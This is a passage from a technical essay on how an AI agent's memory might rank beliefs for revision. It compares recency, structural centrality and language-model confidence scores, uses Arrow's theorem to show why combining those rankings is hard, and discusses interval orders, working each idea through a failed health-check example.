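| a true, b false, check fails | 0.080 | 0.020 | Yes |
| a and b false, check fails | 0.020 | 0 | Yes |

The smallest stable set contains the first two worlds, so the agent believes a and b but has no opinion on whether the check will succeed. This is more sensible than believing all three premises. When the check fails, the agent keeps a and b and concludes that r is false.

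But the set is stable only because 0.288 is slightly more than 0.280. If the probability of a were 0.79 instead of 0.80, the smallest stable set would include the third world as well as the first two. The agent would then have no opinion about the port, and after the failed check it could not tell whether the port number or the rule was wrong. A change of 0.01 in one score would change the diagnosis, and nobody should trust a model's scores to that precision.

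Stable sets are also scarce when the agent has many uncertain beliefs. An agent with thirteen independent beliefs at 0.95 can hold all thirteen, since the probability that they are all true is 0.51. With a fourteenth, that probability falls below one half, and the smallest stable set is so large that the agent believes only that at least two of the fourteen are true. With fifty, it believes only that at least one is true. An agent with a large memory would have to apply the theory to a few questions at a time.

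Updating the probabilities can also lead to different beliefs from revising with the spheres. Suppose an outage has three possible causes, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only stable set contains all three, so the agent has no opinion about which is responsible. If it then rules out the third cause, the old spheres leave it undecided between the other two. But the updated probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43, which makes the first cause stable on its own, so the agent now believes the first cause is responsible. This breaks Inclusion, because the new belief doesn't follow from the old beliefs together with the news. James Delgrande and others identified when the two methods agree. Flaminio and colleagues build on that work and generalise the revision to cover cases where they did not.

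### Probable beliefs and resilient ones

A belief can be very probable and still easy to overturn. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes that an agent store counts of the evidence for and against each proposition. The proposition's probability is the share of the evidence in its favour.

Suppose one belief has 19 reports for it and 1 against, giving it a probability of 0.95, and another has 90 for and 10 against, giving it a probability of 0.90. If ten contrary reports then arrive about each, the first belief falls to 19 out of 30, or 0.63, and the second to 90 out of 110, or 0.82. The second belief is harder to shift even though it started out less probable, so a memory that stored only the two probabilities would rank them in the wrong order for revision.

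The probabilities do rank the two beliefs correctly, however, if the beliefs are independent and the agent learns for certain that they are not both true. The one at 0.90 is then about twice as likely as the other to be false, regardless of how many reports support it. So no ranking of the two beliefs alone can be right both for a run of contrary reports and for a direct conflict between them.

Chong and colleagues also let certainty fade over time, as Nous does. If each count loses 1% of its value at every step, the total never settles above 100, however many reports arrive. This limits how resilient a belief can become.

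### Where a model's scores come from

Developers can get a confidence score from a language model by asking it to state a number, reading the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer. They can also ask a second model to assign the score, as Kumiho does when it reviews its memory in the background.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested the first three methods on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now several generations old. These are the averages for GPT-4o when it stated its confidence and had no supporting evidence to read:

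| Questions | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 92.5% | 73% |
| Trivia | 91.5% | 94% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 92.4% | 24% |

Confidence scores don't need to be calibrated to order beliefs, since a model that overstated every confidence by twenty points would still rank its beliefs correctly. But GPT-4o's calibration error depended heavily on the subject. An agent that ranked its beliefs by these scores would hold on to its mathematical answers as firmly as its trivia answers, although the trivia answers were about four times as likely to be right. The averages don't show whether the scores separated right answers from wrong ones within a subject.

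Kim and colleagues also gave the models evidence of varying quality. Correct evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. Misleading evidence should have lowered confidence in a correct answer, and for GPT-4o it did, slightly. But for GPT-3.5 on mathematics, stated confidence rose from 74% to 93% as accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Irrelevant passages should have had no effect, but they lowered GPT-3.5's confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%. Irrelevant passages from the same field did more damage than passages from an entirely different field, which is a problem for an agent whose memory is mostly about one project.

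The models' stated confidence and their consistency across repeated answers both tended to rise when the evidence came from a more credible source, was more recent or rested on an experiment, but the probabilities they assigned to their words did not reliably rise. An agent's ordering of beliefs could therefore depend on which of these scores its developer chose.

Using a second model to score confidence adds that model's own judgement. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used GPT-4o to score the beliefs that other models expressed in their reasoning. Its scores correlated with those of three other models at 0.75 to 0.78, and with those of two people at 0.88 and 0.72. That agreement is good enough for studying averages over many questions, but in the health check the scores for a and b are only 0.1 apart, and two judges could easily put them in opposite orders. Agreement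 between judges also doesn't show that their scores are accurate. In Singh's experiments, scores based on how confident a statement sounded failed completely when the confident statement was the false one.

### Drifting and giving way

A good reasoner should not be able to predict which way its own mind will change. If it expected further thought to make it more confident, it should be more confident already. He et al. tested this principle by recording a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning on many questions, then measuring how well the starting belief predicted the change. Their Martingale Score is the slope of that relationship. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts ten points higher gains one point more on average.

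He et al. tested six models on forecasting questions, debatable opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about academic papers, with three system prompts. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. A prompt encouraging critical thinking made little difference overall. He et al. call this drift "belief entrenchment", meaning a bias in reasoning rather than an ordering of beliefs.

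Random error in the judge's scores can't explain the result, because if the judge scored a starting belief too high by chance, the next score would probably be lower, which would push the slope below zero. A positive slope could mean that reasoning corrected models that started out too cautious, but on forecasts the set-ups with larger scores were also less accurate, which suggests that much of the drift was harmful. He and colleagues could not show the same for papers. They also found that when two copies of a model debated a forecast, the score was negative in 12 of 18 set-ups and never significantly different from zero.

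Drift would preserve the ordering if it affected every score in the same way, but it can change the ordering when the agent reconsiders some beliefs more often than others. Suppose each reconsideration increases a score's distance from 0.5 by a tenth. If the agent reconsiders the port number a four times, a's score rises from 0.8 to 0.94 and passes b's 0.9, although the agent has learned nothing new about the port.

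Models also abandon beliefs that nothing has contradicted. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on true statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They recorded which statements each model accepted, then asked again after showing it 100 statements that were neither true nor false in the real world. Some were about invented places or things, such as a city called Norminsk, and others were about well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, where SpongeBob SquarePants lives.

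After the invented statements, the median model gave up about half the true statements about cities that it had accepted, and between 49% and 67% of those about words. After the fictional ones, it gave up between 17% and 27% for cities and between 29% and 34% for words. No statement about Norminsk contradicts the fact that Surat is in India, so Vacuity requires an agent to keep all these beliefs. An entrenchment ordering cannot explain the losses, because it determines which beliefs to give up only when there is a conflict.

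The truths that models abandoned were not random. In 15 of the 21 models they included rare or obscure concepts, and in 12 they included technical terms. This fits the idea that models first drop the beliefs they are least confident in, but Dies and colleagues did not compare the losses with the models' earlier confidence. The familiarity in their title refers to the statements that disturbed the models' beliefs, not to the beliefs the models gave up.

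Kim et al. reported average confidence and did not track individual answers. He et al. tracked individual beliefs, but mainly as the models reasoned on their own rather than in response to outside challenges. So none of the three studies shows whether a model's confidence in an answer predicts whether it will keep that answer when challenged. A developer could test this by recording the model's confidence in each of several hundred answers, challenging them all in the same words, and checking whether the abandoned answers had lower scores. Without such a test, the agent's stored scores may have little to do with how the model responds when a user argues with it.

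### The rule gets the blame

An agent that orders its records by confidence gives up r when the health check fails, under either extension rule (Section 4). The engineer therefore looks for a hung process or a check that calls the wrong address.

If the scores are the exact probabilities from earlier, r is the best place to start. Now that the check has failed, r has a 51% chance of being false, compared with 35% for the port number and 18% for the firewall setting. In general, if the premises are independent and the prediction fails exactly when at least one of them is false, the least probable premise is the most likely to be false after a failure.

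But the failure should also make the agent less sure of the beliefs it keeps. The probability that a and b are both true has fallen from 0.72 to 0.51, and the probability of a has fallen from 0.80 to 0.65. Unless the scores are recalculated, the agent's memory will still list a at 0.80.

Suppose the engineer finds that the process is running and the address is correct, so the agent restores r. It has to give up a or b, and it chooses a, which has the lower score. If a move always breaks the check, this is the right choice, because the port number is now wrong with probability 71%. Suppose instead that the careful team from Section 2 runs the service, and the check still succeeds 95% of the time after a move. The scores for a and b stay the same, but a closed firewall is now about eight times as likely as a moved API. The agent still sends the engineer to look for a new port, because its scores,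 like the ranks in Section 2, don't reflect how well a move would explain the failure.

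## Comparing and combining the orderings

Recency, structural centrality and confidence each lead to blaming a different record for the failed health check. This table compares the three orderings, and its last two rows assume the linear rule.

| | Recency | Structural centrality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score tracks | When the system recorded the belief | How many other records depend on it | How likely a model thinks it is to be true |
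| Postulate the raw scores break | Dominance: an old belief can follow from a newer one | Dominance and Minimality: a conclusion can score below a premise that entails it, and an isolated belief scores 0 | Conjunctiveness: two beliefs are usually less likely to be true together than either is alone |
| Repair | Date each conclusion by the oldest record it needs | Add one to every score, and score only records the agent did not infer | Treat the scores as degrees of necessity, or believe only what stays probable |
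| Typical failure | A late mistake overrides a well-tested belief | A false belief survives because many plans rest on it | A confident falsehood outranks a hesitant truth |
| What the agent gives up | a | b | r |
| Diagnosis | Someone has moved the API | The firewall is blocking the port | The process has hung, or the check calls the wrong address |

The repairs make the rankings satisfy the postulates but do not prevent the failures. An agent could date every conclusion correctly and still prefer last night's careless remark to a port number it has used successfully for a month. But combining the three scores might cancel some of the mistakes, since they fail in different ways.

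### Four ways to combine the scores

The agent could compare its records in pairs and rank higher whichever one scores higher on at least two of the three measures. The port number a beats the rule r on in-degree and confidence. The rule r beats the firewall setting b on date and in-degree. But b beats a on date and confidence, so the rankings form a cycle and no record is the lowest.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet found the same pattern in elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* illustrates it with three people who rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Replacing A with r, B with b and C with a gives the rankings by date, confidence and in-degree.

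In *Rational Belief Revision*, Doyle (1991) considers an agent that chooses among whole belief states. If a cycle in the agent's preferences makes each way of restoring consistency worse than another, no way is best. Under Doyle's definitions, which are only first attempts, contraction then changes nothing, and revision leaves the agent believing every sentence in the language.

Cycles are uncommon with so few records. Only 12 of the 216 ways that three scores can rank three records without ties produce a cycle, although cycles become more likely with more records. With only two suspects, a majority always gives an answer. But an agent that settled each pair separately could still end up with the circle of choices that the eight postulates together rule out (Section 1).

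Adding up ranks avoids cycles. Suppose the agent ranks a, b and r on each measure, giving three points to the highest, two to the middle and one to the lowest. Each record then totals 6, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If it also ranks the colour preference d, with scores running from four points to one, a totals 8 while b and r total 9. The agent then gives up a and searches for the API, only because it counted a belief about colours.

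It could add the scores themselves instead, but it would first have to put days, links and probabilities on a common scale. Three reasonable ways of doing so lead to three different diagnoses:

| How the agent rescales each score | Total for a | Total for b | Total for r | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the highest score | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.27 | b |
| Set the lowest of a, b and r to 0 and the highest to 1 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.50 | r |
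| Set the lowest of all four records to 0 and the highest to 1 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 1.85 | a |

A more cautious agent could rank one record above another only when the first does better on every score. This rule puts b and r above the colour preference. It doesn't do the same for a, which the agent recorded three days earlier. It also leaves a, b and r unranked against each other, so it doesn't help with the failed check.

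The last option is to put the scores in a fixed order of priority and consult each one only when those before it tie. Dates almost never tie if the system records them to the second, so an agent that puts recency first in practice uses recency alone. The later scores matter more if the first one is coarse, such as whether a person has checked the record.

### Arrow's theorem

These failures are instances of a general result. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several people's rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, applied his result to default reasoning, in which conclusions hold unless something suggests otherwise. Researchers had proposed many criteria for choosing between conflicting defaults and hoped to merge them into one universal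 theory.

Doyle and Wellman give the example of forecasting whether the New York Mets will win today's baseball game. The team is playing at home, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez in the lineup. Past games that match on all three counts are the most relevant, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable figure. Past home games are less specific but more numerous. Preferring specific evidence therefore leads to a different forecast from preferring reliable statistics.

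Doyle applied the theorem to belief revision. The usual reasons for preferring one belief to another include that it is more specific, more probable, more recent, of longer standing, or from a source with more authority. Two of these, recency and long standing, are direct opposites. Many are also partial, since an authority may have no view on a question and an agent may not know every probability. The conditions for combining them are:

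- Collective rationality: the method works for any set of rankings and produces a single transitive one.
- Unanimity: if some criterion prefers p to q and none prefers q to p, the combined ranking prefers p.
- Independence: the combined ranking of p and q depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Nondictatorship: no criterion fixes the combined ranking regardless of the others.
- Conflict resolution: if any criterion compares p and q, the combined ranking does too.

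Doyle and Wellman proved that no method satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. Each of the four methods tried on the health check violates one. Deciding by majority violates collective rationality, and adding ranks violates independence, which is why the colour preference could affect the diagnosis. Ranking by "better on every score" violates conflict resolution, and a fixed priority violates nondictatorship.

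Doyle and Wellman concluded that rational methods could not improve much on rigid priorities, but Doyle was also dissatisfied with rigid priorities because he expected that people would have to keep adjusting them by hand. He also objected to the linear rule, which applies a rigid priority to records. Suppose an agent learns that either one record is false or a thousand others all are, and the single record scores slightly higher than any of the others. The linear rule keeps the single record and discards the thousand. If the thousand came from separate sources, the single record is far more likely to be wrong.

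The theorem rules out only methods that work for every possible set of rankings. A method could still do well on the rankings that occur in practice, and Doyle suggests looking for restrictions on the rankings. The theorem also applies only to rankings, whereas dates, in-degrees and confidences are numbers. An agent could fix in advance how to weigh these numbers against each other, for example by treating ten days of age as equivalent to a 0.1 drop in confidence. Adding a record to memory would then never change the order of the others.

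But the agent needs a way to set the rate, and, as with beliefs that fade over time (Section 6), one rate will not suit every attribute. A sensible rate would depend on how often beliefs about that attribute turn out to be wrong after ten days, and estimating this means using age as evidence about truth.

### A different ordering for each type of belief

Park proposes choosing an ordering by the type of belief. A preference, such as "prefers cool tones", would rank by date. A fact, such as the API's port, would rank by the number of sources the agent derived it from. An inference, such as "the deployment likely failed due to DNS", would rank by its confidence score. Park argues that this is compatible with Gärdenfors and Makinson's postulates as long as the beliefs within each type are totally ordered.

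Kumiho's facts are logically independent of each other, so total orderings of the separate types can always be merged into one total ordering of the records. The threshold rule can then extend the merged ordering to every sentence. But there are many ways to merge the orderings, and they lead to different revisions.

Suppose the agent found the port number in two places and the firewall setting in one, so that a ranks above b, and that it counts r as an inference. Then r could go above both facts, below both, between them, or level with either. All five arrangements preserve the order within each type. When the check fails, the agent gives up r if r is below b, and b if r is above b. If r and b tie, the ordering doesn't determine which is wrong.

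A total ordering within each type is therefore not enough, because the postulates also require the agent to rank, for example, a port number against a colour preference (Section 2). Such comparisons are also common in practice, because agents usually draw inferences from facts, and when a prediction fails, often either the facts or the rules that connect them could be wrong. Park's proposal works best when the old and new beliefs fill the same slot, as when a favourite colour changes from blue to black.

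Park mentions a fixed priority, a weighted combination and "better on every score" as ways to complete the ordering, and leaves the choice open. If facts always ranked above inferences, the agent would give up r after every failed check, even if r had correctly predicted a hundred earlier results and the port number came from one old setup guide.

Even within a single type, the proposed orderings can fail. Port numbers are facts, but they change. If ten documents list the port as 8080 and one new notice changes it to 9090, counting sources favours the outdated 8080. Whether a value can change seems a better guide to which ordering to use than whether it is a fact or a preference. The agent would also need to classify each belief correctly, and "the client prefers warm colours" could be classed as either a preference or a fact about the client.

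### When two sources count as one

Counting sources makes sense only if they are independent. Two sources are independent on a question if, given the true answer, knowing what one reports doesn't help predict what the other will report. A wiki page copied from the setup guide is not independent of it, because any mistake in the guide will also be on the page.

Suppose that, before hearing from any source, an agent assigns probability 0.5 to the port being 8080. Each source says "8080" with probability 0.8 if the port is 8080 and 0.2 if it isn't.

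| Reports that the port is 8080 | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two sources, the second always copying the first | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two sources, the second copying the first half the time | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| Two independent sources | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |

Park's proposal counts links to sources but doesn't check whether the sources are independent. In a memory graph, the agent can easily do a partial check by following the links back from each source and counting only distinct origins. Five nightly summaries of the same conversation would then count as one source. But the agent cannot tell from the graph whether two origins share a source outside it, such as an engineer who wrote both the guide and the wiki page from memory.

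Sources can be independent for one kind of error but not another. If the agent reads a configuration file on day 1 and again on day 8, it is unlikely to misread the file the same way twice, but if the file is wrong, both readings will be wrong. Connecting to port 8080 guards against both errors. So before counting two sources separately, the agent should ask whether a single mistake could explain both.

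Sources also differ in strength. If a connection to 8080 is a hundred times as likely to succeed when the API is there as when it is not, one successful connection multiplies the odds by 100, while three independent reports of the kind in the table together multiply them by 64. The agent would do better to multiply the odds by each independent source's likelihood ratio than to count sources. This is close to adding strengths in the version of ranking theory described in Section 8.

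### Beliefs that cannot be compared

Merging scores or types is difficult only because the postulates require the agent to compare every pair of beliefs (Section 2). The agent could instead leave some pairs unranked, such as a port number and a rule.

Rott's generalised entrenchment (1992) does this by taking "strictly more entrenched" as the basic relation and letting some pairs of beliefs be incomparable. It keeps the continuing up and continuing down conditions (Section 3). It also requires that if q and s both rank above p, then "q and s" does too.

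Lindström and Rabinowicz keep Transitivity, Dominance, Minimality and Maximality. They replace Conjunctiveness with the weaker condition that if q and s are each at least as entrenched as p, then so is "q and s". When the agent can compare every pair, the two conditions are equivalent. When q and s are incomparable, their conjunction ranks strictly below both.

Their approach gives "better on every score" a firmer basis. Following a suggestion from Rott, they take several total entrenchment orderings and rank q at least as high as p only if all of them do. The result always satisfies their postulates, and they proved that every ordering with incomparable beliefs can be built this way. An agent could therefore apply the linear rule separately to its dates, in-degrees and confidences, and keep only the comparisons on which the three orderings agree.

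The drawback of allowing incomparable beliefs is that a revision can have several acceptable results. In a total ordering, there is a single largest fallback consistent with the news. With incomparable beliefs there can be several, and each leads to a different revision. For the failed check, these are the three diagnoses in the table at the start of this section, and the agent keeps the colour preference in all of them. Each result is consistent and contains the news. If the news had not contradicted the agent's beliefs, the only result would have been plain expansion.

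The agent could believe only what the three results share. It would then believe that the check failed, that the user prefers cool colours, and that exactly one of a, b and r is false. These beliefs summarise its position well, and they are much more than it would have if it gave up all three records. But an agent that does this can violate Subexpansion, much as in the example of the parent who wears a ring (Section 4).

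Doyle objects that the part shared by all the acceptable results is usually not an acceptable result itself, so the agent would do better by its own standards to pick one. Doyle and Wellman give an example on each side. A hungry donkey prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay, but the hay is near and the apples are far away, so it starves if it refuses to choose. A parent whose two fighting children each say the other started it, however, should not simply believe one of them. An agent that can test the port and the firewall in a few seconds is more like the parent and can put off choosing, but if the service is down and there is time for only one repair, it is more like the donkey and has to pick.

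*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak 2026) allows for scores that are too close to rank by giving each possible world a range of ranks instead of a single one. One world is strictly more plausible than another only if its range ends before the other's begins. To revise by p, the agent finds the p-world whose range ends earliest and treats as possible every p-world whose range begins no later than that endpoint. Rott used such interval orders for contraction in 2014.

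Suppose the agent ranks worlds by confidence, as the threshold rule does, but stretches each rank into a range 0.25 wide. Leaving the colour preference aside, these are the ranges for the three diagnoses:

| Record that is false | Range |
|---|---|
| r | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| a | 0.80 to 1.05 |
| b | 0.90 to 1.15 |

The range for r has the lowest upper end, 0.85. The range for a starts below 0.85 and the range for b does not, so the agent keeps b and suspects both r and a. A small change in a score can still move the agent between suspecting one record and suspecting two, but it can no longer switch the agent from one definite diagnosis to another, as a change of 0.01 can when the agent treats the scores as exact.

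Of the eight AGM postulates for revision, interval orders can violate Vacuity and Subexpansion. Losing Vacuity is serious. In an example based on Booth and Varzinczak's, an agent believes that if it is raining, the road is wet, and then learns that the road is dry. This is consistent with its beliefs, yet the agent fails to conclude that it isn't raining, because the ranges of the two worlds where the road is dry overlap. The agent can restore Vacuity by ensuring that the range of every world consistent with its beliefs ends before the range of any other world begins. The ranges in the health check meet this condition.

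The health check still violates Subexpansion. After the check fails, the agent trusts b and suspects r and a. If an engineer then confirms r, and the agent simply adds this to its beliefs, it concludes that a is false. But if it had learned of the failure and r together, the remaining suspects would have been a and b, and because their ranges overlap, it would have had no opinion about which was false. Subexpansion requires it to conclude that a is false in this case too. With scores of 0.8 and 0.9 from a model whose judgements could easily be off by 0.1, having no opinion seems better.
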